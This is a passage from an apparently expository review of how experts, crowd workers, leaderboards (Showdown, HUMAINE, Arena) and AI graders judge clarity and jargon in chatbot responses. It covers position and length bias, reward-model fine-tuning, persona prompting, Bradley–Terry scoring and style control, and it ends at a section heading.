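Experts can agree closely when they rate specific qualities. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how far responses to people in distress soothed them (kappa 0.80) or helped them see their situation differently (kappa 0.69). Pairs of laypeople agreed much less, with intraclass correlations of 0.27 or lower. So asking a specific question isn't enough by itself to produce close agreement, and the experts' clinical training probably helped. A developer might get similar agreement about jargon by describing a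 reader to graders and training them to look for terms that reader wouldn't know, but the graders could agree with each other and still be wrong about which terms the reader knows.

### Differences by profession

Two companies have published larger comparisons between groups of users. Scale AI sells data labelling, and Prolific runs a platform that researchers and AI companies use to recruit paid participants. Both benefit commercially if developers believe that the choice of graders matters. That is a reason to look closely at how large the differences are, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

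Scale AI says that Showdown's voters use its Outlier platform, where it can verify their profession and education. Gu and colleagues analysed 108,176 Showdown comparisons to test whether including the voter's profession helped a statistical model predict the votes. If profession made no difference, their test statistic would have averaged about 209. It was 393, and 305 after they allowed for the topic of the prompt.

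This result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with so many votes, even a small effect would be detectable. Gu and colleagues report, for example, that in 32,535 comparisons about coding, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did.

However, the engineers and the other users had asked different questions. Engineers asked more about running large systems and securing software, while other users asked more about spreadsheets and AI models. In medicine, health professionals asked more about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, and the public asked more about sleep, exercise and skin conditions. Controlling for broad topic doesn't remove differences like these. If an engineer and a beginner prefer different models, they may have different tastes, or one model may be better at the harder questions. To separate these explanations, Scale would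 need to show both groups the same responses to the same prompts.

Gu and colleagues looked only at overall preference, so their results can't show whether professionals tolerate more jargon in their own field, although this would be one plausible reason for the differences.

### Differences by age and country

Petrova et al., who work at Prolific, describe the method behind the company's HUMAINE leaderboard in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, they picked a winner or a tie overall and on four criteria: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety.

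People found it easier to choose a winner on style than on task performance. Ties made up 17–20% of style verdicts in every age group, while ties on task performance rose from 32% among people aged 18–34 to 39% among those aged 55 and over. Only about 10% of overall verdicts were ties, so many people must have chosen an overall winner without seeing a difference in task performance.

Some models ranked quite differently on task performance and communication style. Grok 3, for example, came second on performance and eighth on style. But the style question covers language, tone, personality and whether the amount of detail is appropriate, so a model could lose on style because its answers were cold or too brief, even if every sentence was clear.

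In a pilot study for HUMAINE, 514 Americans used models for six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, and rated each conversation on 30 qualities, including "Clarity" and "Detail and Technical Language". The ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers concluded people weren't making fine distinctions between many of the qualities, and they reduced the list to four broad ones.

This is a reasonable way to shorten a survey, but it doesn't show that clarity and technical language are unimportant. The participants rated whole conversations with different models, which could differ in quality in many ways at once. Controlled pairs might have separated the effect of clarity from those other differences.

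Age made the largest difference to the overall rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Many of the models had such similar scores that a small change in score could move a model several places in the ranking. Older and younger people may also have asked about different things, as engineers and other users did on Showdown. The results are good evidence that a leaderboard based mainly on young voters could mislead a developer with older users, but they don't show that older people prefer plainer language.

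### GPT-5.6 on HUMAINE in July 2026

Prolific published results for the three GPT-5.6 models the day after OpenAI released them (Bhatia, 2026, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*). More than 2,000 people had compared them with other models in nearly 2,900 conversations. By then the leaderboard had 54 models.

| Model | Overall rank | Task performance | Communication style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 14 | 29 |
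| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 35 | 38 |

Participants compared Terra and Sol directly in 199 conversations. Among those who picked a winner, 74% chose Terra for task performance and 61% chose it for communication style. About four in ten task-performance votes across the leaderboard are ties, so the 74% may come from only about 120 people. Even so, the two figures suggest that participants saw a larger difference in what the models did than in how they communicated, which a single overall vote would not have shown.

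Bhatia attributes the models' middling ranks partly to style. Participants who preferred another model often said the GPT-5.6 response was brief or lacked warmth. Bhatia doesn't report complaints about jargon or dense wording, but Clark and colleagues found that recent models, including GPT-5.6, use more unusual wording than human writers do. Dense wording could have contributed to the low ranks for style, but a vote on style doesn't show whether a participant objected to dense wording, brevity or coldness.

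Model rankings differed little between the American and British groups. Terra's average rank was 24 across American groups and 27 across British ones, Sol's was 36 and 39, and Luna did slightly better in Britain. Bhatia considers about 1,100 comparisons per model enough to place a model in a tier but not to fix its exact rank, so a gap of three places could easily be chance.

### Studies that asked about clarity

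Jha, Gu and colleagues, and Salinas and colleagues analysed overall preferences. Lin and colleagues asked about the merits of business proposals, and HUMAINE's question about style is too broad to isolate clarity. So none of these studies can show whether experts, crowd workers and the public disagree about which response is clearer or has less jargon. Several smaller studies did ask about clarity, but none gave all three groups the same controlled pairs.

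*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared therapists' answers with chat models' answers, and both general users and therapists tended to find the models' answers clearer. One possible reason for the agreement is that advice about feelings needs few technical terms, so therapists and their clients find much the same sentences easy. The result may not hold for a subject like pharmacology, where physicians know many words that patients don't.

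The readers in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* came from scientific and technical fields other than the one they were reading about. They favoured the simplified summary for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements and for simplicity in 70. Their comments and highlights also showed that replacing terms such as "latent variables" and "NP-hard" with general phrases made the text less precise. A specialist might have chosen the original for its precision, but no specialists made the same comparison in the study.

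Expert approval may also be a poor guide to what other people find easy to follow. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) concerns chatbots' answers to questions such as what to do about a partner who tracks someone's phone. Participants rated how hard the answers were to follow and how confident they felt about them. They rated the answers that experts had called perfect no better than the others. Experts called only 22 answers perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The experts could also have been right about the content of an answer that people found hard to follow.

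When two texts differ greatly in jargon, differences between readers may matter less. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, 21 people without medical training rated how understandable radiology reports were. The original reports averaged 1.5, and versions simplified by three language models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4. Participants with a university degree gave an average rating of 3.70, and those without one gave 3.33, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a real effect of education, but simplifying the reports changed ratings by about seven times the difference between the two groups.

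## How AI models grade clarity and jargon

AI graders are much faster and cheaper than people, so developers use them for comparisons they couldn't afford to run with experts or crowd workers. Unlike any human grader, they can interpret nearly every established term, so they may not flag "bradykinin" as a word that would confuse a patient.

### One comparison, in both orders

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a short grading prompt. It tells the model that it will see a real user's query and two responses and must judge which response is better. The model must answer "Response 1", "Response 2" or "Tie" in a fixed, machine-readable format, then give a brief reason. The prompt doesn't mention clarity or what the user knows. Because the model writes the verdict first, the reason may not describe how it reached the verdict.

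To grade the cough pair, a developer would insert the patient's question, then Response A, then Response B. Suppose the model outputs "Response 2", which is B. The developer then repeats the comparison in a fresh session with B first. If the model now outputs "Response 1", B has won both times. If it outputs "Response 2" again, it has picked B once and A once, so the result depended on the order.

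When a grader's verdict on a pair of responses changes with their order, developers can drop the pair or count it as a tie. Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs, each with a plain version and a version full of jargon. The plain version wins in both orders in 50 pairs, the jargon version wins in both orders in 30, and the verdict changes with the order in 20. The plain version's win rate is 62.5% if the developer drops the 20 conflicting pairs, and 60% if each counts as half a win. The difference is small here, but a developer who reports only the 62.5% hides that the grader had no stable preference on a fifth of the pairs.

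The program that reads the verdicts can also distort the result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of AI graders debated their verdicts over several rounds, and some pairs became much more accurate. But when the program couldn't read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a win for the first response, and the researchers didn't log how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the program being able to read more verdicts in later rounds.

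### Position bias and length bias

AI graders can show position bias, a tendency to favour the response in one position, which Arena also found among its voters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this bias in 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Each model judged pairs of responses in both orders, using MT-Bench, a set of responses with expert verdicts. An unbiased grader would choose the first response half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of half, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19.2 points away.

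This average can hide a lot of inconsistency. A grader that picked whichever response came first on 10% of pairs, and whichever came second on another 10%, would have a position bias of zero, yet its verdict would depend on the order in a fifth of cases. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model's verdict changed when the order did. Among the 16 models they tested this way, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. They switched off the models' reasoning and used only one prompt, so other set-ups could give different figures.

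Yang and colleagues found a similar range on 419 pairs from LLMBar, which contains responses designed to mislead graders. Reversing the order of the two responses changed 32% of the smallest tested model's verdicts and 12–15% of verdicts by four larger MiniMax models.

Asking the same grader again doesn't solve the problem. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated their tests, because it was consistently biased. Yang and colleagues took the majority of several votes from one model. With their smallest grader, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Panels of different models also improved accuracy less than they would have if the models' mistakes had been independent. Adding more graders won't help if they all overlook a term because they know it.

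Length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer response even when the extra words add nothing. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model. They conclude that length bias is now small, at least with their prompt.

Yang and colleagues found more length bias when they added the same harmless filler to responses. On their measure, the bias was 0.547 for the smallest model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. MiniMax M2.7 was in both studies, and its correlation in the first was only 0.0004. This is probably because extra length in ordinary responses is sometimes useful and sometimes padding, so the effects can cancel out. Adding filler is a better test of length bias because the extra words are known to be useless.

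In the cough example, length bias would help Response B, which is longer. An AI grader could therefore pick the response that suits the patient without noticing the jargon.

### Controlled pairs for jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues separated jargon from length and other features by making controlled pairs. For jargon, they used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o produce the responses in three steps:

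1. Answer the question.
2. Rewrite the answer for a technical audience, with specialist terms.
3. Rewrite that version for non-experts, with everyday words in place of the terms.

Graders compared the versions from steps 2 and 3. The researchers didn't use the original answer because any rewrite can change a text in unintended ways, and comparing two rewrites reduces this problem. They used the same method to make responses longer, put them into lists, add flattery, or replace a few specific claims with many vague ones. The flattery pairs used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, and the vagueness pairs used 100 research questions about language technology.

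The method can slightly change a sentence's content as well as its wording. One example in the paper turns a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and weight into "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". The jargon version also mentions the breakdown of fat, which the plain sentence doesn't.

Three online workers in the United States or Britain judged each jargon pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because this required knowledge of the field. They compared these human judgements with the choices of four reward models (models that score responses for training chat models) and three AI graders: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

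People chose the jargon version 20.9% of the time, and the reward models chose it 47.5%. The human figure matches 19 of the 91 pairs that had a clear majority. With so few pairs, the true human figure could be from about 14% to 30%, still well below the reward models' rate.

The reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon, although people had a clear preference. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Picking the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would have led to disagreement on about 49%, so the models' choices predicted people's choices no better than chance.

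The reward models also chose the longer version more often than people did (60.1% against 33.7%). They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so that preference isn't necessarily a fault.

The three AI graders differed from people most on length and vagueness, and less on jargon. They also chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer graders may do better.

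The people in this study were crowd workers judging answers to other people's questions. Their judgements are a reasonable guide to what a general reader wants, but a physician might have chosen the technical version more often.

### Where the indifference to jargon came from

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one was in list form, it was preferred 65.5% of the time.

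People seem to like jargon much more in this data than in the controlled pairs, most likely because technical terms in ordinary responses tend to come with other advantages, such as more detail. Hosking and colleagues, for instance, found fewer factual errors in more complex responses. A reward model trained on ordinary pairs can't easily separate a preference for the terms from a preference for the detail.

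To correct this, the researchers took pairs in which neither response contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the losing response. They fine-tuned the reward models on 750 of these altered pairs and 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. They did much the same for the other features. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
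|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

After fine-tuning, the reward models chose the jargon version about 22% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. Their average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. For lists and flattery, fine-tuning didn't bring the models' choices closer to people's, probably because the models hadn't been choosing those versions too often before.

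In every altered pair, the response with added jargon lost, regardless of who had asked the question. A model trained on these pairs might therefore penalize jargon too heavily for expert readers, marking down Response A even when a physician wants it. An unchanged average score on a general test wouldn't rule this out.

### Does the verdict follow the feature?

A developer could instead ask the AI grader specifically about clarity. There is some evidence that this works better than a readability formula, though still imperfectly. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements of readability on five datasets. The rank correlations ranged in absolute value from 0.49 to 0.73 for an AI grader with no examples in its prompt, and from 0.15 to 0.58 for a Flesch grade formula.

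However, an AI grader could agree with people without judging the substance of a response. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a program that used only surface features of the responses, such as length and punctuation, and it still predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

One proposal is to test a grader in two ways. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the feature being graded, and it should change after an edit that does. A grader that always gives the same answer passes the first test but fails the second.

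The researchers tested how AI graders respond when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. AI models edited the claims, and three people checked what each edit did. That left 246 edits that made a claim go too far, for example by deleting "may" or extending a result to a wider population, and 96 that changed only formatting, word order or formality. Seven AI graders scored the claims, and the researchers set a cut-off for each grader so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the irrelevant edits.

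On average, the graders' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of these edits, and Llama 4 Scout after 9.3%. The graders did particularly poorly on edits that made a claim more certain by removing a hedge such as "may", changing their verdicts after only 21.0% of them.

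The seven graders were mostly small, inexpensive models, so the largest models may well detect more. The paper's abstract also describes an effect of asking models to be accurate, but the results section lists that effect as not measured.

Chen and colleagues didn't test clarity, but they found that changing a claim from formal to informal wording altered only 5.3% of verdicts. That is good when the question is about evidence, but a grader that ignored wording couldn't judge clarity.

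The same method would work for jargon. A developer could delete "a substance your body makes" from Response B and ask which version is clearer to a patient. A good grader should choose the version with the explanation, and swapping two equally plain words should not affect its judgement. The developer would need to check the edits with real readers, because even small explanations can cause disagreement. When Chen and colleagues added short phrases that described something more precisely, one annotator thought 32 of 46 additions changed what the claim said, while the other two almost never thought so.

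### Giving the grader tools

For some qualities, an AI grader can look for evidence outside the text. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave graders web search and code execution. A model first decides whether a tool would help assess the responses. If so, it runs the tool on them and uses the results to choose between them. If not, an ordinary AI grader chooses.

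The table shows how often graders chose the correct response. The detailed prompt included an instruction for the model to write its own answer before judging.

| Responses | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Difficult programming problems | Detailed | 38% | 72% |

Tools helped most with code. Without them, the graders did worse than chance because they tended to prefer GPT-4's faulty programs to the correct ones. For factual answers, better instructions alone produced most of the gain. Results were mixed for difficult maths problems, and on one set the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with them. The graders were from the GPT-4 generation, and current models may need less help.

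A grader can't use a search or a program to check clarity in the same way. It can search for evidence that bradykinin builds up when someone takes an ACE inhibitor, but the search won't show whether this patient knows the word "bradykinin". The closest equivalent would be a test with real readers, but developers use AI graders to avoid running such tests.

### Telling the grader to judge as a novice

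Telling the grader to judge as a patient who has never heard of bradykinin may not be enough, because experiments on related tasks suggest that instructions alone often don't stop a model's own knowledge from affecting its judgements.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to take Norwegian reading tests as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11. They told the models that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly. Each company's more capable model was even less realistic than its less capable one.

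The models were also poor at predicting which questions pupils would find hard. Two separate groups of pupils agreed closely on this, with a correlation of 0.895, but the correlation between pupils and models was only 0.24 to 0.33. Even random guessing did better, at 0.41, probably because questions with more possible answers are harder for everyone.

Balog and Bakken then had the models pick out at most four facts from the text and answer the questions without seeing it again. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between the model's average score and the pupils' fell from 27.9 percentage points to 3.7, but the correlation for difficulty rose only from 0.24 to 0.30. The model now made about as many mistakes as a pupil, but mostly on different questions. For grading jargon, this mismatch is a more serious problem than a gap in average scores, because a grader has to know which terms will confuse the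 reader.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a model can identify the limits of a character's knowledge and still ignore them when playing that character. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model can read the Spanish but should answer as someone who doesn't understand it.

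Zhang also ran each scene with a different hidden object and place to account for lucky guesses. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters revealed the content of speech they couldn't understand 66.7 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Yet when Zhang asked the models separately whether the character understood the speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes.

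Commercial models did much better, which is the best evidence that telling a model to judge as a novice could work. Five of the six that Zhang tested stayed within 9 points of the guessing level. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 26 points away, but only 3 points away when it reasoned for longer. These results could depend on details of the prompt, though. In one test, changing the format and the question moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points away.

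Giving the models only what the character could perceive stopped the leaks. The same fix doesn't work for jargon, because a developer can't remove a grader's knowledge of the word "bradykinin" the way they can remove a Spanish sentence from a prompt.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a possible way around this. A second model would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and the first model could use the fact only with that probability. For the cough pair, the second model might estimate that one patient in 50 knows "kininase II", so the grader would treat the term as unknown almost every time. The approach depends on good estimates of what people know.

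None of these experiments asked a model to compare two responses, so they don't show whether a grader told to judge as a novice would choose as novices do. Judging as a novice may be easier than acting as one, because a model could recognise that "kininase II" would confuse a patient without being able to imitate the patient's mistakes. A developer could test this by giving the same controlled pairs to real patients and to an AI grader, running the grader with and without the instruction.

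### Predicting which terms a reader won't know

Zhang's models were better at identifying what a character understood than at responding as that character. This suggests asking the grader to list the terms the intended reader won't know, instead of asking it to respond as that reader.

Wu, Wang and Guo (2025), in *Explain Less, Understand More*, studied this task with about 11,000 labels from 11 computer scientists, who had marked terms in research abstracts as familiar or unfamiliar. In an earlier experiment on the same data, GPT-4 predicted each researcher's labels using some of their publications. It found 98.7% of the unfamiliar terms, but only 47.6% of the terms it flagged were unfamiliar. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged every term would find 100% of the unfamiliar ones.

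In this experiment, GPT-4 identified jargon but underestimated how much readers knew. As a grader, it might therefore penalise Response A for terms that a physician uses every day.

Training on the reader's own labels helped considerably. Wu, Wang and Guo trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each researcher's labels, and it reached an F1 score of 77.9 out of 100, compared with 64.2 for GPT-4. Trained on the same number of labels from the other ten researchers, it reached only 64.7. The 11 participants worked in the same broad field, so a patient and a physician probably differ more than these researchers did.

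A tenth of a reader's labels plus that person's publications was enough for a score of 77.0. Most patients have no publications, but a chat service could ask them about a few terms. For readers outside research, *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4* (2024) describes prompts that list what a person regularly reads about, what they have studied, and how they rate their own expertise. It also treats missing a term as a worse error than flagging one needlessly, which seems right for patients, since an unnecessary explanation takes only a few seconds to read.

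### Why a grader might miss jargon

At least three things could plausibly explain why a grader that knows every term might fail to penalise jargon, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them.

One possible explanation is that the model has no sign that a term is hard. Tullis and Feder argued that people lose such signs as they learn. A language model that has read thousands of medical papers may process "airway afferents" as easily as "nerves in your airways". This is a hypothesis, and the comparison with people could be misleading, because a model may also have learned from its training data which terms writers usually explain.

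Another possibility is that the model detects jargon but has learned not to penalise it. The results for reward models favour this explanation. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples cut how often they chose jargon by more than half. Since the fine-tuning can't have removed their knowledge of what the terms mean, they must have been able to detect jargon well enough to learn to penalise it.

The simplest explanation is that the grader's prompt didn't identify the reader. A grader instructed only to pick the better response has to infer whether a patient or a physician asked the question, and if it infers a physician, it may be right to choose Response A.

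Invented terms like Cruz and Lombrozo's "dryholysis", which a model can't have learned, could help test the first explanation. A developer could show an AI grader plain answers paired with versions containing either real or invented terms, and name the same novice reader each time. If the grader penalises invented terms much more than real ones, its knowledge of the real terms is probably affecting its judgement. If it penalises neither, the developer could ask it to list the terms the reader won't know. If it lists them correctly but still chooses the jargon version, it can identify the unfamiliar terms but gives them too little weight, and fine-tuning or a clearer question would be the better remedy.

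## How votes are turned into scores

The simplest score for a chat model is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. But a model that has mostly faced weak opponents can have a higher win rate than a better model that has mostly faced strong ones. Leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each chat model one number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

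P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the predicted odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance.

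A computer adjusts the models' strengths until the recorded votes, taken together, are as probable as possible. Real votes rarely fit perfectly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 60% of the time, and each pair has met equally often. No set of strengths matches all three results, so the best fit is a compromise that predicts about 57% for A against B, 57% for B against C, and 63% for A against C.

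Leaderboards usually convert strengths into points like chess Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The lead in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A 55% win rate means odds of 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.22 to 1, which is a lead of about 35 points.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a leaderboard has to fix one model's score and measure the others from it. Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 on its Showdown leaderboard. When Showdown launched in September 2025, GPT-5 Chat was first with 1,112.6 points and Claude Opus 4.1 was second with 1,093.6. On the usual Elo scale, a 19-point gap means GPT-5 Chat would win about 53% of comparisons between the two if their responses matched in length, formatting and loading time, which Scale AI adjusts for.

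### Ties and margins of error

Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each model. Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20, and 40 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a 60% win rate and a lead of 70 Elo points. Dropping the ties gives A a 67% win rate and a lead of 120 Elo points. For HUMAINE, Petrova et al. instead use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that treats a tie as a separate outcome.

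How a scoring method treats ties matters because ties are common. In a draft paper, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist Caoui (2025) analysed about 129,000 English-language votes from Arena. Of these, 17.2% were ties and another 14.7% were "both bad".

Caoui's own formula keeps some of the information in "both bad" votes. It assumes that a user has a minimum standard and votes "both bad" when neither response meets it. If u and v are the values of the two responses relative to that standard, then:

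P(both bad) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(u) + exp(v))

Voters would choose "both bad" 33% of the time for two responses that each have a value of 0, but 6% of the time for two that each have a value of 2. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two responses would be zero in both pairs.

Scores also have margins of error. Arena now publishes each model's rank and a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the models' margins allow. If three models are clearly ahead of a model and five others have margins that overlap with its own, its rank spread is 4 to 9. These margins account for random variation in the votes but not for the choice of voters, so more votes from the same kind of people only make the average for those people more precise.

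### How the mix of readers can change the winner

Suppose patients choose the plain Response B to the cough question 80% of the time, and physicians reading for themselves choose it 30% of the time. If each group casts half the votes, B's win rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The same arithmetic applies to any two groups that disagree.

| Patients in the pool | Physicians in the pool | B's win rate | B's lead in points |
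|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | +241 |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | +35 |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | −70 |
| 0% | 100% | 30% | −147 |

Response A wins when physicians make up four-fifths of the pool, even though no reader has changed their mind. With 10,000 votes from the even pool, the margin of error would be only about one percentage point, so a developer might feel confident that B is slightly better. But B is much better for patients and much worse for physicians.

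The same arithmetic can produce a false trend. If a leaderboard's voters gradually shifted from an even mix to 80% physicians, a model that writes like Response B would lose 105 points against one that writes like Response A, even if neither model changed.

Arena's prompts have shifted in a similar but milder way. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, the new votes came with longer, harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that scores would move slightly. Arena also weights votes so that models with few comparisons still count fairly, but this weighting doesn't balance patients' votes against physicians'.

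### Separate scores and what they cost

One remedy is to fit a separate set of scores for each audience. The leaderboard would then show B 241 points ahead among patients and 147 points behind among physicians, and a developer could look up the scores for the relevant group.

A developer who needs a single number could weight the groups to match the product's users. If 90% of them are patients, B's win rate is 75%. Caoui similarly reweights the Arena prompts to match the topics people bring to ChatGPT, because maths and coding make up 21% of the prompts in the Arena data but only about 5% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Reweighting by topic can't correct for differences between Arena's voters and ChatGPT's users, and Caoui notes that Arena attracts researchers, engineers and early adopters.

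Both remedies require knowing who is voting. In November 2025 Arena added a leaderboard for expert-level prompts and eight for occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare, but it assigns votes to them based on the prompt, not the voter. The cough question could count towards the medical leaderboard whether a patient or a physician typed it.

Separate scores also need more votes. Suppose a developer wants to know whether patients have any preference between two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about:

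n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 785 verdicts

The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a vote when the true split is even, and 0.05 is the distance from 50% to 55%. The developer would need another 785 verdicts from physicians and 785 from each additional group.

Arena requires 1,000 votes before it lists a model. Splitting them among five audiences would leave 200 each. Even if every vote compared the model with the same opponent, 200 would be enough to detect a win rate of about 60% but not 55%.

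Strong preferences take far fewer verdicts to detect. By the same formula, about 22 verdicts would reveal the patients' 80% preference for Response B, and about 49 would reveal the physicians' preference for A. A developer could therefore start with a small sample from each audience and collect more only where the result is close. Showing that two groups differ is harder because both win rates are uncertain. If the true win rates are 55% and 50%, it takes about 1,560 verdicts per group.

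These numbers hold only if the verdicts are independent. If 50 patients each give 16 verdicts, the 800 verdicts reflect only 50 people's tastes, so the real margin of error could be much wider.

### Style control

Voters tend to choose longer responses. Scale AI found that a response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Leaderboards use a method called style control to estimate how models would compare if their responses had the same length and formatting.

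Li and colleagues introduced style control to Chatbot Arena in 2024 by adding features of the responses to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a − b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄)))

Each x is the difference between the two responses in one feature (length, headers, bold type or lists). Each w is a weight that shows how much that feature helps a response win. The computer fits the weights along with the strengths.

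The formula uses relative differences. For length, it divides the difference by the total length of both responses, so a 20-token difference is large between responses of 20 and 40 tokens but small between responses of 500 and 520. Measured in words, the gap for the cough pair is (47 − 15) ÷ (47 + 15) = 0.52 in favour of Response B. The researchers then rescaled the features to make their weights comparable.

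LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, gave length a weight of 0.249 in the original version of the post, *Does style matter?*, and gave the other three features weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the time. Without length in the formula, the weight for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the responses that contained them.

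The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed. Several models share sixth place in the first column because they were tied.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
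| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After style control, two small models, Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini, fell below most of the leading models. This fits the suspicion that prompted the analysis, which was that GPT-4o mini ranked too high and the Claude models too low. But it doesn't prove that the new order is right, because the order depends on which features the researchers choose to control for.

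Scale AI's Showdown, for example, controls for length, formatting and loading time. OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, but was ninth again with all three controls. Oddly, users preferred slower responses, and Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

In 2025 Arena also tried adding two features, the number of emojis and the tone of the response. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With these features included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

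The ranking code that LMArena has published still includes style control. In August 2025, Arena switched its leaderboard for web-search responses back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style affected those votes differently. Besides correcting for position bias, Arena has since May 2026 corrected for the advantage a model has when a model from the same developer wrote the earlier part of the chat. None of these controls measures jargon.

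### Could a leaderboard control for jargon?

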